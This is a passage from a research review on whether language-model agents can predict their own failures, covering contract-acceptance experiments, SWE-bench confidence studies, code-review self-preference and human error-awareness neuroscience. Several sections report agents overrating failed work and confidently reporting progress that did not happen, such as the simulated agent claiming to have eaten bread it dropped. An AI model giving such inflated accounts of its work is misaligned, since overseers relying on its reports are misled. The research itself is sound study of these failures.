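A perfect forecaster accepts all the solvable jobs and none of the others, so it earns $0.50 × (1 − 0) = $0.50 per job, or $4.50 on average over nine jobs. Accepting every job or declining every job earns nothing on average.

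The experiment is an easier test of self-knowledge than it appears, because it leaves out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed. On those tasks, a model would need to know its own particular weaknesses. The remaining tasks are either easy for every model or too hard for every model, so a general sense of difficulty is enough to tell them apart. Tasks of these two kinds also accounted for most of the link between confidence and performance in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*.

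### Earning more by declining more

By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about 50%, the rate of a perfect forecaster, and its profits rose even though its AUROC did not improve. GPT 4.1's AUROC rose slightly, but it accepted about as many jobs as before and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first, with only slight gains in AUROC. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets, although it is more capable than some of them.

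An overconfident model can earn more without getting better at telling solvable jobs from unsolvable ones, because overconfidence keeps it from using the ability it already has. Suppose a model is offered 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable jobs. It estimates a 90% chance of success on 35 of the solvable jobs and 15 of the unsolvable ones, and a 70% chance on the rest, which gives an AUROC of 0.70. Since every estimate is above the break-even point of 50%, it accepts every job and earns nothing. If it accepted only the jobs it rated at 90%, it would make a profit with the same estimates and the same AUROC.

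| Policy | Solvable jobs accepted | Unsolvable jobs accepted | Profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 50 | 50 | $0 |
| Accept half at random | 25 | 25 | $0 |
| Accept only jobs rated 90% | 35 | 15 | $0.20 |
| Perfect forecaster | 50 | 0 | $0.50 |

Lowering every estimate by 25 points and keeping the cut-off at 50% would have the same effect. Declining jobs at random would not help, so the rise in Sonnet 3.5's profits depended on an ability it had from the start to tell solvable jobs from unsolvable ones. The acceptance rate alone is a poor measure of anticipation, because a model that decided by coin toss would accept about 50% of jobs, as a perfect forecaster would. A better measure is the share of solvable jobs accepted minus the share of unsolvable jobs accepted, which in this experiment equals twice the profit in dollars.

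Some of the caution may have come from the instructions. Barkan and colleagues told the models to decline any contract they were not confident about, and said that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence. The models had these instructions from the first contract, so the instructions can't by themselves explain the change by the ninth. But after every contract, the models also received a reminder to reflect on their record. The experiment didn't test the reminders without the results, so it can't separate the effect of failing from the effect of repeated advice.

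### Still above 50% after repeated failures

Every model's average estimate stayed above 50%, even on the ninth contract, and GPT 4.1's barely changed. Some stroke patients also predict success again after a failure, but they were rating the same action twice, while the models were rating a new task each time.

As with the stroke patients, a prediction that stays too high can still be a reasonable compromise between earlier beliefs and new results. Nobody told the models that half the jobs were unsolvable. A model that starts with an estimate of 80%, fails four of its first eight jobs and gives equal weight to its starting estimate and its results should lower its estimate to 65%. An average estimate that hardly changes after eight results is much harder to defend.

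Models that decline jobs also have a more flattering record, because it omits the results of every declined job, including those that would have failed. The model in the example above, accepting only jobs it rates at 90%, would succeed on 35 out of 50, or 70%. As it got better at avoiding failures, it would have less evidence that its estimates were too high. Barkan and colleagues' description of the models as having failed half the time in their experience is true only of a model that accepts jobs indiscriminately.

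### A model that chooses its own problems

In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked a newer model, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, to pick 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of solving (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). They later excluded 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's average estimate of its chance of success on the other 87 was 61.7%, and it solved nine, or 10.3%.

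Solving nine open problems is a considerable achievement, but if the model had won a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure, as in Barkan's terms, it would have lost $69. Accepting only the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, of which it solved four, would have reduced the loss to $9, or from $0.79 to $0.53 per problem. To break even, a supervisor would have needed to reject most of those 17 as well.

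The estimates seem to have ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. But there were only nine successes, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.52 to 0.91. Even that range depends on the problems being independent, and five of the nine solutions came from two groups of linked problems.

Choosing one's own jobs tends to make overconfidence worse. If some estimates are too high and others too low, the overestimates are more likely to pass the cut-off. An agent whose errors average zero across all problems can therefore still be overconfident about the ones it selects. The design also gives no information about problems the model rated below 50%, some of which it might have solved.

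### Whether stated confidence drives the choice

A model could state one probability and act on another. To check, Barkan and colleagues grouped the contract decisions by the model's profit so far. For each level of profit, they found the stated probability that worked best as a cut-off between accepted and declined jobs. On average, these cut-offs correctly sorted nearly all the decisions.

The fit is most informative for models that declined many jobs. A model that accepted 95% of its jobs would score at least 95% with a cut-off of zero, even if its estimates were unrelated to its decisions.

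The next step was to work out how much each model seemed to value money. At the cut-off, a rational contractor is indifferent between accepting and declining. If u(w) is the value, or utility, of having w dollars and p is the cut-off, then:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Only relative values matter, so the researchers set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. If a model with no profit has a cut-off of 70%, then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0, and u(−1) is about −2.3. This model therefore weights losing a dollar about 2.3 times as heavily as gaining one. If the cut-off is also 70% when the model is a dollar ahead, then 0.7 × u(2) = 1, and u(2) is about 1.43. The second dollar therefore adds about 0.43, less than half as much as the first.

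Barkan and colleagues found that utility rose with wealth for every model, as it should for a rational agent, and that every model was averse to risk. They conclude that the models made approximately rational decisions given their estimates of their chances of success, but did badly because those estimates were too high.

The equation guarantees the first of these results. Rearranged, it says that p times the value of the next dollar equals (1 − p) times the value of the last one. For any cut-off between 0 and 100%, the two values therefore have the same sign, so utility always rises. The only evidence that the models were rational is how consistently they kept to a cut-off.

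Risk aversion here just means that the cut-off was above 50%. Loss aversion would produce this result, but so would following the instruction to decline when not confident. The model may also discount its own estimates, giving an estimate of 80% but acting as if its chance of success were about 50%. If so, it anticipates failure better than its stated estimates suggest. Sonnet 3.5 could be an example, because its acceptance rate fell much further than its average estimate. The contract data alone can't distinguish these explanations.

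The reply format also encourages consistency between the estimate and the decision. Each model wrote its estimate immediately before its decision, so the estimate could have influenced the decision or merely served to justify it. Kumaran (2026) separated the two steps in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Models answered a question and rated their confidence without knowing that they would face a choice. Later they saw the answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

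Stated confidence still predicted the decision, and did so better than it predicted whether the answer was right. For ratings on a ten-category scale, the AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for the decision than for correctness. A simple cut-off on confidence could produce such a difference, so Kumaran also removed the part of stated confidence explained by the probability the model assigned to its answer when choosing it. The remainder still predicted the decision but was barely better than chance at predicting correctness.

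Stated confidence may therefore measure how ready a model is to stand by its answer, as well as how likely the answer is to be right. If this is also true of advance estimates for code, their close link to decisions in Barkan's data is not evidence that they reflect the chance of success. But advance estimates may differ, because Kumaran's ratings came after an answer and these come before the model has written any code.

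The link also seems to weaken when the stakes change. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer while keeping the reward for a right one at one point. If the penalty is λ points and declining scores zero, a model should answer only when its probability of being right is at least:

λ / (1 + λ)

A penalty of one point gives Barkan's break-even probability of 50%, while a penalty of ten raises it to 91% and a penalty of 100 to 99%. The models almost never declined, and their behaviour hardly changed as the penalty rose. When ten models faced penalties of ten points or more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, their decisions matched what their own stated confidence implied in only 12 to 62% of cases. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made little difference, but an outside rule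 that applied the correct cut-off to the same confidence ratings reduced the losses of all ten.

The two studies are compatible if models use their confidence to sort tasks but do not adjust the confidence they require to the stakes. Barkan's penalty was always a dollar, so the experiment could not reveal a failure to adjust. The situations also differ, because Barkan's instructions encouraged models to decline jobs, which is ordinary for a contractor, whereas declining to answer an exam question goes against what most of a model's training rewards.

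Agents can also fail to act on evidence much more direct than a probability. In *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), an agent working on terminal tasks identified 54 of 64 obstacles but met the strict standard for acting on them in only 26 cases. Part of that gap may come from the scoring procedure, which gave credit only if the agent itself produced the required record of abstaining.

### Running estimates on longer jobs

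Barkan's third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project. One task did not run, leaving 499. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, which run commands to do things like read a file or test a change. After every call, it estimated the chance that it would eventually succeed, and after submitting its work, it estimated the chance that it had succeeded. The tasks are too long for a model to solve silently before its first estimate, so Barkan and colleagues could include models that reason before replying.

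They told the agents that their estimates mattered more than their success, and that some tasks might be impossible for them. All ten of the models they tested, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, were still overconfident. (They counted one model with two reasoning settings as two.)

Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. A steady rise is a sign of poor calibration, as it was for the chatbots whose estimates rose after answering. Among the OpenAI models, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, although it was the weakest model in the experiment.

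The two families also differed in discrimination. AUROC rose during the task for all the OpenAI models except GPT 5.1 with medium reasoning, and for the other four it was significantly higher after the fact than after the first tool call. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first, then fell below its starting value. These models quickly became confident on tasks they would solve, which raised the AUROC, but their confidence slowly caught up on tasks they would fail.

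Suppose a model initially estimates a 70% chance of success on every task. After a few steps, its estimates might rise to 90% on the tasks it will solve and only 73% on the rest, which clearly separates the two groups. That separation is lost if the estimates rise to 92% on nearly every task. This may happen because an agent accumulates edits and test results whether or not its solution is right, and treats them as signs of progress. Several Sonnet models regained some ability to distinguish solved tasks from unsolved ones when Barkan and colleagues asked them to reflect on the finished work, so they had not lost all the relevant information.

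The way the researchers handled finished tasks may have exaggerated the late decline. If an agent submitted its work after 20 calls, they reused its last estimate for the remaining 50. The later figures therefore combine reused estimates from short jobs with current estimates from long ones. If the long jobs were more likely to fail, their estimates could keep rising while those for short jobs stayed fixed. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the first estimate and the after-the-fact one.

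Agents' confidence can fall during a long task and still be too high. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents estimated their chance of success at 77% on average at the halfway point and 65% at the end, but they succeeded only 31% of the time. The expected calibration errors, 0.46 and 0.34, were equal to the average overconfidence. This is possible only if none of the groups of estimates used to calculate the errors was too low on average.

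Later judgements can also become more accurate without becoming better calibrated. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as agents acting in a physical or simulated environment. Before starting, the models generally predicted that they would complete nearly everything. All eight judged the final outcome more accurately afterwards, but their confidence in those judgements was also higher, and their calibration errors still ranged from 9 to 35 points.

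In Barkan's experiment, reasoning models also did no better than the others, and sometimes worse, on both overconfidence and discrimination. The researchers had expected them to give better estimates and to correct their estimates as they worked.

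## Coding agents asked for their odds before, during and after a task

Kaddour and colleagues had one agent estimate whether another, built on the same model, would succeed at a coding task. In Barkan's experiments, the agent that did the work also gave the estimates. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates before, during and after each of 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose solutions change an average of 107 lines of code in four files. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. A patch counted as a success if it passed tests that neither agent could see.

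### A second copy of the same model

Before the task, the estimating agent could read the task description and the code but not run or change anything, because an agent that began a solution might judge its own draft rather than the task. During the task, it read the record of the work so far and considered whether the approach was sound and whether the coding agent seemed confused. Afterwards, it saw the code with the patch applied, but not the steps that produced the patch. It still could not run the code, though a human reviewer normally would.

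"Self" therefore means the same weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) but a different episode, as if a patient were judging an attempt by someone with an identical injury. Some of Marcel's paralysed patients were more realistic about the examiner than about themselves, so this setup could make a model look more self-aware than it would be about its own work.

Two other experiments suggest that the effect is small. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches and rate their correctness out of ten. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 when the patch appeared in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated it in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. The models erred mainly by rating their incorrect patches too highly. Merely telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect, so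 the drop in AUROC comes from rating the patch in the same conversation.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, made a similar comparison on about 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. When four models stated their confidence at the end of their own work, their AUROCs ranged from 0.70 to 0.83. When a separate run of the same model reviewed the work, AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.83, and no model did worse. Using a second copy of the model is therefore unlikely to explain why Kaddour's estimates were poor.

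### Too high before and after

After seeing the finished patches, the GPT estimator gave them an average 73% chance of passing, and 35% passed. Gemini's average estimate was 77%, compared with a pass rate of 22%, and Claude's was 61%, compared with 27%. The bracketed ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | True success rate | Average estimate before | AUROC before | Average estimate after | AUROC after |
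|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 73% | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |

The AUROC was higher before the task than after it for all three models, even though the pre-task estimator had less information. None of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues give no intervals for Gemini, but with only 22 successes, either of its figures could be off by up to about 0.14.

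They consider the pattern suggestive because the advance estimate was better for all three models, but this is weak support. If the two estimates were equally good, this result would still occur by chance one time in eight, and the models were not independent tests because they worked on the same tasks. The data do not establish that advance estimates are better, but there is also no sign that seeing the patch helped.

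Taken at face value, the estimates were less accurate than always answering 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Brier scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.77 for estimates made before the task and from 0.36 to 0.65 for those made after it.

Kaddour and colleagues also report that 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%. This asymmetry mostly follows from the high average estimates. An agent that answered 80% for every task would show an even larger one, with figures of 100% and 0%.

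### Faulty tests in the benchmark

The true rates are also uncertain. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. An automated check with human supervision put the share at 27.4%, and experienced engineers put it at 34.1%. Some tests fail correct patches because they require details that the task description doesn't mention. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Another audit, in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as written.

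Broken tests could account for part of the overconfidence, but not most of it. Suppose the tests for 30 of the 100 tasks rejected every patch, including correct ones. GPT would then have solved 35 of the other 70, or 50%, while Gemini would have solved 31% and Claude 39%. The estimates made after the task would still be 22 to 46 points too high. Some tasks have the opposite fault, with tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass.

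Correct patches wrongly marked as failures also move the AUROC towards 0.5. If GPT had really solved half of the 30 broken tasks, 15 of its 65 apparent failures would be correct patches, and correcting for them would raise its after-the-fact AUROC only from 0.58 to about 0.60. A rerun could use *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which repairs or discards faulty tasks and keeps 642 of the original 731.

### Doubt about good and bad work alike

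The agents' confidence fell steeply during the task. It was lower at the last check than at the first in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, a drop that Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet".

| Model | Average estimate at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps | AUROC at the same points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
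| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

The agents' confidence fell almost equally on runs that eventually succeeded and runs that eventually failed, and the average estimates for the two groups stayed within five points of each other. A supervisor who stopped every run in which the agent's confidence fell would therefore have thrown away good work along with the bad. Similarly, a patient who became less confident halfway through every task, whether or not it was going well, would not have emergent awareness.

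Claude's estimates dropped more on runs that succeeded (46 points) than on runs that failed (38 points, p = 0.04), which fits the fall in its AUROC. This is one of three such tests, so the difference could be chance. Gemini, by contrast, may have become better at telling successes from failures. Its AUROC rose to 0.64, but with 22 successes the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.78.

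Claude's average estimate also rose once the work was finished, from 17% three quarters of the way through to 61% for the completed patch. The first estimator read a record of the work that may have included errors and abandoned ideas, while the second saw only the result. The estimates may have fallen because unfinished work looks bad, and recovered because a finished patch looks tidy. Barkan's Sonnet models, judging their own work on SWE-bench Verified, became more confident instead of less.

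Mid-task confidence also predicted success poorly in web research. In *Last Step Matters*, five models searched for answers to hard questions, and no measure of uncertainty, including stated confidence, had an average AUROC above 0.60 at the halfway point. Stated confidence reached 0.85 at the last step. *Last Step Matters* attributes the difference to agents changing direction. On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one switch to a new line of search, and the average was 8.5 switches per run. An agent's doubt about its current line of search is a weak predictor of the outcome if the agent is about to abandon that line. This could also explain weak mid-task estimates in coding, but not why Kaddour's estimators were still near chance when they saw the finished patch.

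Estimates made during a task can be informative when the agent gets clear feedback. The agents in *EmbodiedMonitor* did household tasks in a simulator and forecast which parts of each task they would complete. They changed their forecast from one report to the next only 12.5% of the time, but when they did, its accuracy rose by 36 to 59 points on average, depending on the model.

The models could still misread what had just happened. In one case, the simulator made an agent drop the bread it was supposed to eat. The model took its empty hand as a sign that it had eaten the bread and reported progress with 88% confidence, although the bread was visible on the floor and the agent was as hungry as before. False reports of progress also raised the models' confidence that they would eventually succeed, though less than true reports did.

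### Looking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a different prompt for reviewing finished patches. With the standard prompt, the estimator reviewed the patch and estimated the probability that it was correct. With the other, it had to find problems, such as edge cases the patch did not handle, before giving an estimate. The average estimate fell to 61% for GPT, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude. All three were still 20 to 40 points too high, but they were better calibrated than the advance estimates and the standard reviews. These reviews cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for the standard ones.

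As with the chatbots' revised totals, a lower estimate isn't necessarily better informed. To find out whether the bug-finding prompt added information, Kaddour and colleagues measured how far it lowered the estimates for passing and failing patches. If the prompt only makes the reviewer more pessimistic, both should fall equally and the AUROC should stay about the same. If it helps the reviewer find real faults, estimates should fall further for the failing patches.

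| Model | Drop on passing patches | Drop on failing patches | p-value for the difference | AUROC, standard → bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

The prompt seems to have lowered GPT's estimates without making them more informative. It may have made Gemini's and Claude's estimates more informative, but neither difference is significant.

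On one patch that failed, the bug-finding reviewer found information that the standard reviewer had missed. The task was to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, return an extra identifier for each book. The standard reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition to a list of fields and estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function would leave the new field out, and estimated 25%.

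Kaddour and colleagues also corrected GPT's standard estimates with Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve to estimates and their outcomes. This reduced the expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. The result confirms that calibration can improve without a second review, but the corrected estimates are no more useful for choosing between patches. Because the estimates have an AUROC of 0.58, a fitted curve will place most patches close to the average success rate of 35%, much as Agent C answered 40% to everything.

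Prompts that require criticism can also make reviewers reject good work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models asked to justify their verdict and propose a fix often rejected correct code. An evaluator who tested such a prompt only on faulty patches would mistake the extra rejections for better judgement.

### Patches by another model

Models may favour their own work, which could explain the overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini review both their own and each other's patches. GPT's average estimate was 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's (p = 0.001). Gemini's was 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. They conclude that GPT prefers its own patches, while Gemini also prefers GPT's.

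A simpler reading is that both reviewers judged GPT's patches to be better. GPT rated them 23 points higher than Gemini's, and Gemini rated them 19 points higher. If both ratings reflect the same difference in quality and an equal preference for the reviewer's own work, quality accounts for 21 points and self-preference for only two. GPT solved more of the 100 tasks, so the reviewers may have been right.

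Self-preference can't be the main cause, because both models were also overconfident about each other's patches. The experiment did not include Claude as a reviewer.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found overconfidence with three other ways of asking agents for their confidence, and suggests that this is because agents have reason to justify an action once they have committed to it. Kaddour's estimators had not committed to anything, so their overconfidence must have another cause.

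### Whether a plausible patch misleads the reviewer

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch anchors the reviewer, who stops thinking about how hard the task is because the patch looks reasonable. In their example, the task was to add support for a new dark-mode setting to qutebrowser, a web browser. The estimator that saw only the task gave a 45% chance of success. It identified the biggest risk as not knowing the setting's exact name in Chromium, the underlying browser software. The coding agent couldn't look up that name, but its patch filled one in anyway. The estimator that saw the patch gave an 82% chance of success because the logic "seems sound", but the patch failed.

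The averages don't show the same effect. If plausible patches generally reassured reviewers, estimates should be higher after the task than before it. GPT's average estimate rose by about three points, Claude's fell by about three, and Gemini's fell by 22. The 37-point jump on the qutebrowser task is therefore unusual. Anchoring could still reduce the AUROC without changing the average, by raising estimates for bad patches and lowering them for good ones, but it is hard to see why a plausible patch would lower an estimate. The difference in AUROC is also not significant, so it may be due to chance.

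The bug-finding results are also mixed evidence. If the prompt counteracts anchoring, it should restore the AUROC to its level before the task. It did for Claude and Gemini but not for GPT.

The two AUROCs also measure partly different abilities. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, distinguishes between recognising which tasks are hard and telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Before starting a task, an agent can only do the first, because there is no attempt to judge yet, but a reviewer can do both. Kaddour's data have only one attempt per task for each model, so we can't tell from them whether reviewers overlooked the difficulty of the task or could not see what was wrong with the patch.

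In a later experiment, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 review 90 patches that other agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. The patches were chosen for being plausible, and all had passed the tests in SWE-benchVerified. By stricter standards, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. Most of these labels came from stronger tests in *SWE-ABS*, where Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that about one in five patches the benchmark accepted were wrong.

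These reviewers could write and run their own tests, unlike Kaddour's. They still accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches, depending on the model and its effort setting, and rejected only two to seven of the 35 correct ones. For a yes-or-no verdict, the AUROC is the average of the share of correct patches accepted and the share of wrong patches rejected.

| Model | AUROC at low, medium and high effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
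|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 0.64, 0.74, 0.74 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 2, 2, 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.64, 0.66, 0.71 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 2, 3, 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.69 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 2, 7, 4 |

The shift-versus-signal test also applies to changes in effort. Going from low to medium effort, Opus caught 11 more wrong patches without rejecting any more correct ones, so it had become better at telling them apart. Haiku caught 8 more but also rejected 5 more correct ones, and its AUROC didn't change, so it had only become stricter. Its AUROC improved at high effort.

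These results fit the idea that seeing a plausible patch leads a reviewer to accept it unless the reviewer puts in a lot of effort. Whenever a model gave its verdict without reasoning first, it accepted the patch. But the experiment included no estimates of the chance of success made without seeing the patch, so it can't show that seeing the patch made judgement worse. Some of the faults may just have been hard to find. The labels are also open to dispute, because for 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the task may not have required what the failing test checked. Without those 32, no model showed a clear benefit from high effort at the preset threshold, although having fewer patches also makes any benefit harder to detect.

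Language models can also be strict reviewers. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test by Mahmud in which 12 current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy circuit designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but they rejected between 2 and 59% of the correct ones. If anchoring on finished work were a general weakness of language models, they should have missed more bugs.

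### Newer models and other tasks

The closest tests on newer models change the task, the kind of estimate or both, but they show fairly clearly that judgements of finished work are not generally close to chance. The four models Zhang tested reached AUROCs of at least 0.70 on SWE-bench Verified, and several of the OpenAI models Barkan tested distinguished their successes from their failures better after finishing than at the start.

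*EmbodiedMonitor* used eight models from late 2026. Confidence was a better guide after the task than before it for five of them, and a worse one for three. The AUROCs after the task ranged from 0.69 to 0.86. They measure how well confidence separated a model's right judgements from its wrong ones, not successes from failures, so they are not directly comparable with Kaddour's. But the results don't support a general rule that agents judge better with less information.

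Coding agents have remained overconfident about their own work. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to rebuild programs from a compiled copy and its documentation, then to score their work from 0 to 100 before learning how many hidden tests it had passed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average, and their scores had little relation to their results. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes giving scores in the mid-90s to work that passed fewer than half of the tests.

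Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than ten points. This doesn't necessarily show better self-assessment, because it passed 96.8% of the tests on average, which left almost no room to overestimate, and Moore found that models underestimate their scores on the easiest tests. When Opus 5 failed badly, it was as overconfident as the others. Asked to rebuild the programming language PHP, both it and GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that the work had gone poorly but still estimated their scores at about 70%. Opus 5 scored 7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14.5%.

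## Errors that are registered but not reported

When a patient says nothing after a mistake, or an agent rates a failed patch highly, the error may never have registered. Or it may have registered in a form that the patient or agent can't put into words. A patient may also know about the error and prefer not to mention it. To tell these cases apart, researchers need evidence other than the report, such as electrical activity in the brain, behaviour, or the numbers inside a model.

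### Two electrical responses to a mistake

Electrodes on the scalp pick up two responses when a person makes an error, such as pressing the wrong key. The error-related negativity is a dip in voltage over the front of the head at about the moment of the error. The error positivity is a rise in voltage further back, roughly 200 to 400 milliseconds later.

For years, researchers thought that only the later signal, the error positivity, depended on awareness. Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier (2013), in *Error awareness and the insula*, review experiments in which people had to look away from a target that suddenly appeared. People often glance at the target and correct themselves without noticing the error. In the early experiments, the error-related negativity followed these errors whether or not people noticed them, but the error positivity followed only the errors they noticed.

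In some later experiments, however, the early signal was also smaller for unnoticed errors. Klein and colleagues describe awareness of an error as the result of accumulating evidence. This evidence can include the feel of the movement, a view of its result, a conflict between two responses, or a change in heart rate. On this account, the early signal reflects single pieces of evidence and the later signal reflects the total, so an error can leave some trace in the brain but too little for the person to notice it.

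The account also helps explain which errors people miss. In fast key-press tasks, healthy people usually detect at least 90% of their errors, because they know the right answer and can tell they pressed the wrong key. They are much worse at detecting errors of judgement, which they often make with high confidence. Many faults in code are probably errors of judgement. The agent that guessed the name of a browser setting, for example, had no correct name to compare with its guess.

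### Seven patients who could announce their errors

If awareness depends on the early signal, people who lose that signal should miss their errors. *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling* (Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues, 2015) tested this in seven men with damage to the rostral anterior cingulate cortex and adjoining areas, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The comparison groups were seven men with brain damage outside the frontal lobes and seven healthy men.

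On each of 512 trials, the participant saw three arrowheads in a column and pressed a key to show which way the middle one pointed. On half the trials, the outer two pointed the other way, and nearly all the errors occurred on these trials. Half a second after the key press, a question mark appeared, and the participant said "correct" or "wrong" in Italian.

The table shows the average voltage, in microvolts, around the time of the key press. The last column is A′, which combines how often participants said "wrong" after errors with how often they said it after correct responses. It can be read like an AUROC.

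| Group | After errors | After correct responses | Difference | A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal damage | −3.7 | −1.9 | −1.8 | 0.977 |
| Damage elsewhere | −6.1 | +4.4 | −10.6 | 0.977 |
| Healthy | −4.4 | +5.2 | −9.6 | 0.990 |

In the frontal patients, the early signal was nearly the same for errors and correct responses, yet they reported their errors about as accurately as everyone else. The later signal did not differ significantly between the groups. A person can apparently become aware of an error even if the early signal carries little information about it.

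The frontal patients still had a negative voltage after errors, similar to that of the other groups, but they also had one after correct responses, which was abnormal. Similarly, the confidence of Kaddour's coding agents fell during both successful and unsuccessful runs.

The patients may have kept a useful part of the early signal, since with seven people the 95% confidence interval for their difference runs from about −4.2 to +0.6 microvolts. All three groups also scored close to the maximum for detecting errors, so the task could have revealed only a large loss of awareness. The task also included a prompt about every response, whereas O'Keeffe's patients had to remember to say "hit" without one.

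The frontal patients reported their errors but did not become more accurate on the trials that followed, and Maier and colleagues conclude that adjusting after an error depends on the early signal. The stroke patients who admitted a failure and then predicted success again had a comparable problem, although they were predicting the same action rather than responding to the next item in a fast test. Maier and colleagues chose their patients by the site of the damage, so the results don't show whether people with anosognosia would also report their errors if asked after each one.

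### The later signal in head injury and Alzheimer's disease

The later signal is a better candidate for a marker of awareness, but it does not always differ between patients and healthy people. In *Cognitive control of conscious error awareness*, Logan, Hill and Larson (2015) gave 24 people with moderate or severe head injuries and 37 controls a task that produces many unnoticed errors. Participants had to press a key for each colour word unless the word repeated or its ink matched its meaning. If they pressed by mistake, they had to signal the error by pressing a different key on the next trial.

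The error positivity was larger for noticed than for unnoticed errors in both groups, and its size did not differ significantly between the groups. Only the controls got better at noticing errors as the task went on. In earlier work from the same laboratory, the size of the error positivity was related to the gap between patients' and caregivers' ratings of everyday abilities. This fits Dockree's finding that noticing errors is linked to general self-knowledge.

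Finding no difference between the groups is weak evidence that none exists. The brain recordings covered only 19 of the patients, which gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. Logan and colleagues had to leave out five patients who made too few noticed or unnoticed errors, or who could not do the task accurately. Some of them may have been the least aware patients in the study.

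Following the same people over time avoids some of the difficulties of comparing groups. In *The dual-path hypothesis for the emergence of anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease*, Andrade, Guieysse and colleagues (2023) describe their study of 51 people with deposits of amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. At the start, all 51 complained of poor memory but had normal cognition. They took a word-recognition test while the researchers recorded both error signals. Over five years, 15 developed Alzheimer's disease. The later of the two signals shrank in these 15 and grew in the other 36. By diagnosis, the 15 had also become less aware of their cognitive difficulties.

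This would be expected if the later signal tracks awareness, but the decline in memory could have contributed to both changes. Someone who has forgotten whether a word was on the list has little evidence that an answer was wrong, so the signal could shrink even if the system for monitoring errors still works. Andrade and colleagues cite evidence that poor memory alone doesn't explain the monitoring failures in Alzheimer's disease. Still, the timing can't establish that a weaker signal caused the unawareness, because the sample was 15 people who were declining in several ways at once.

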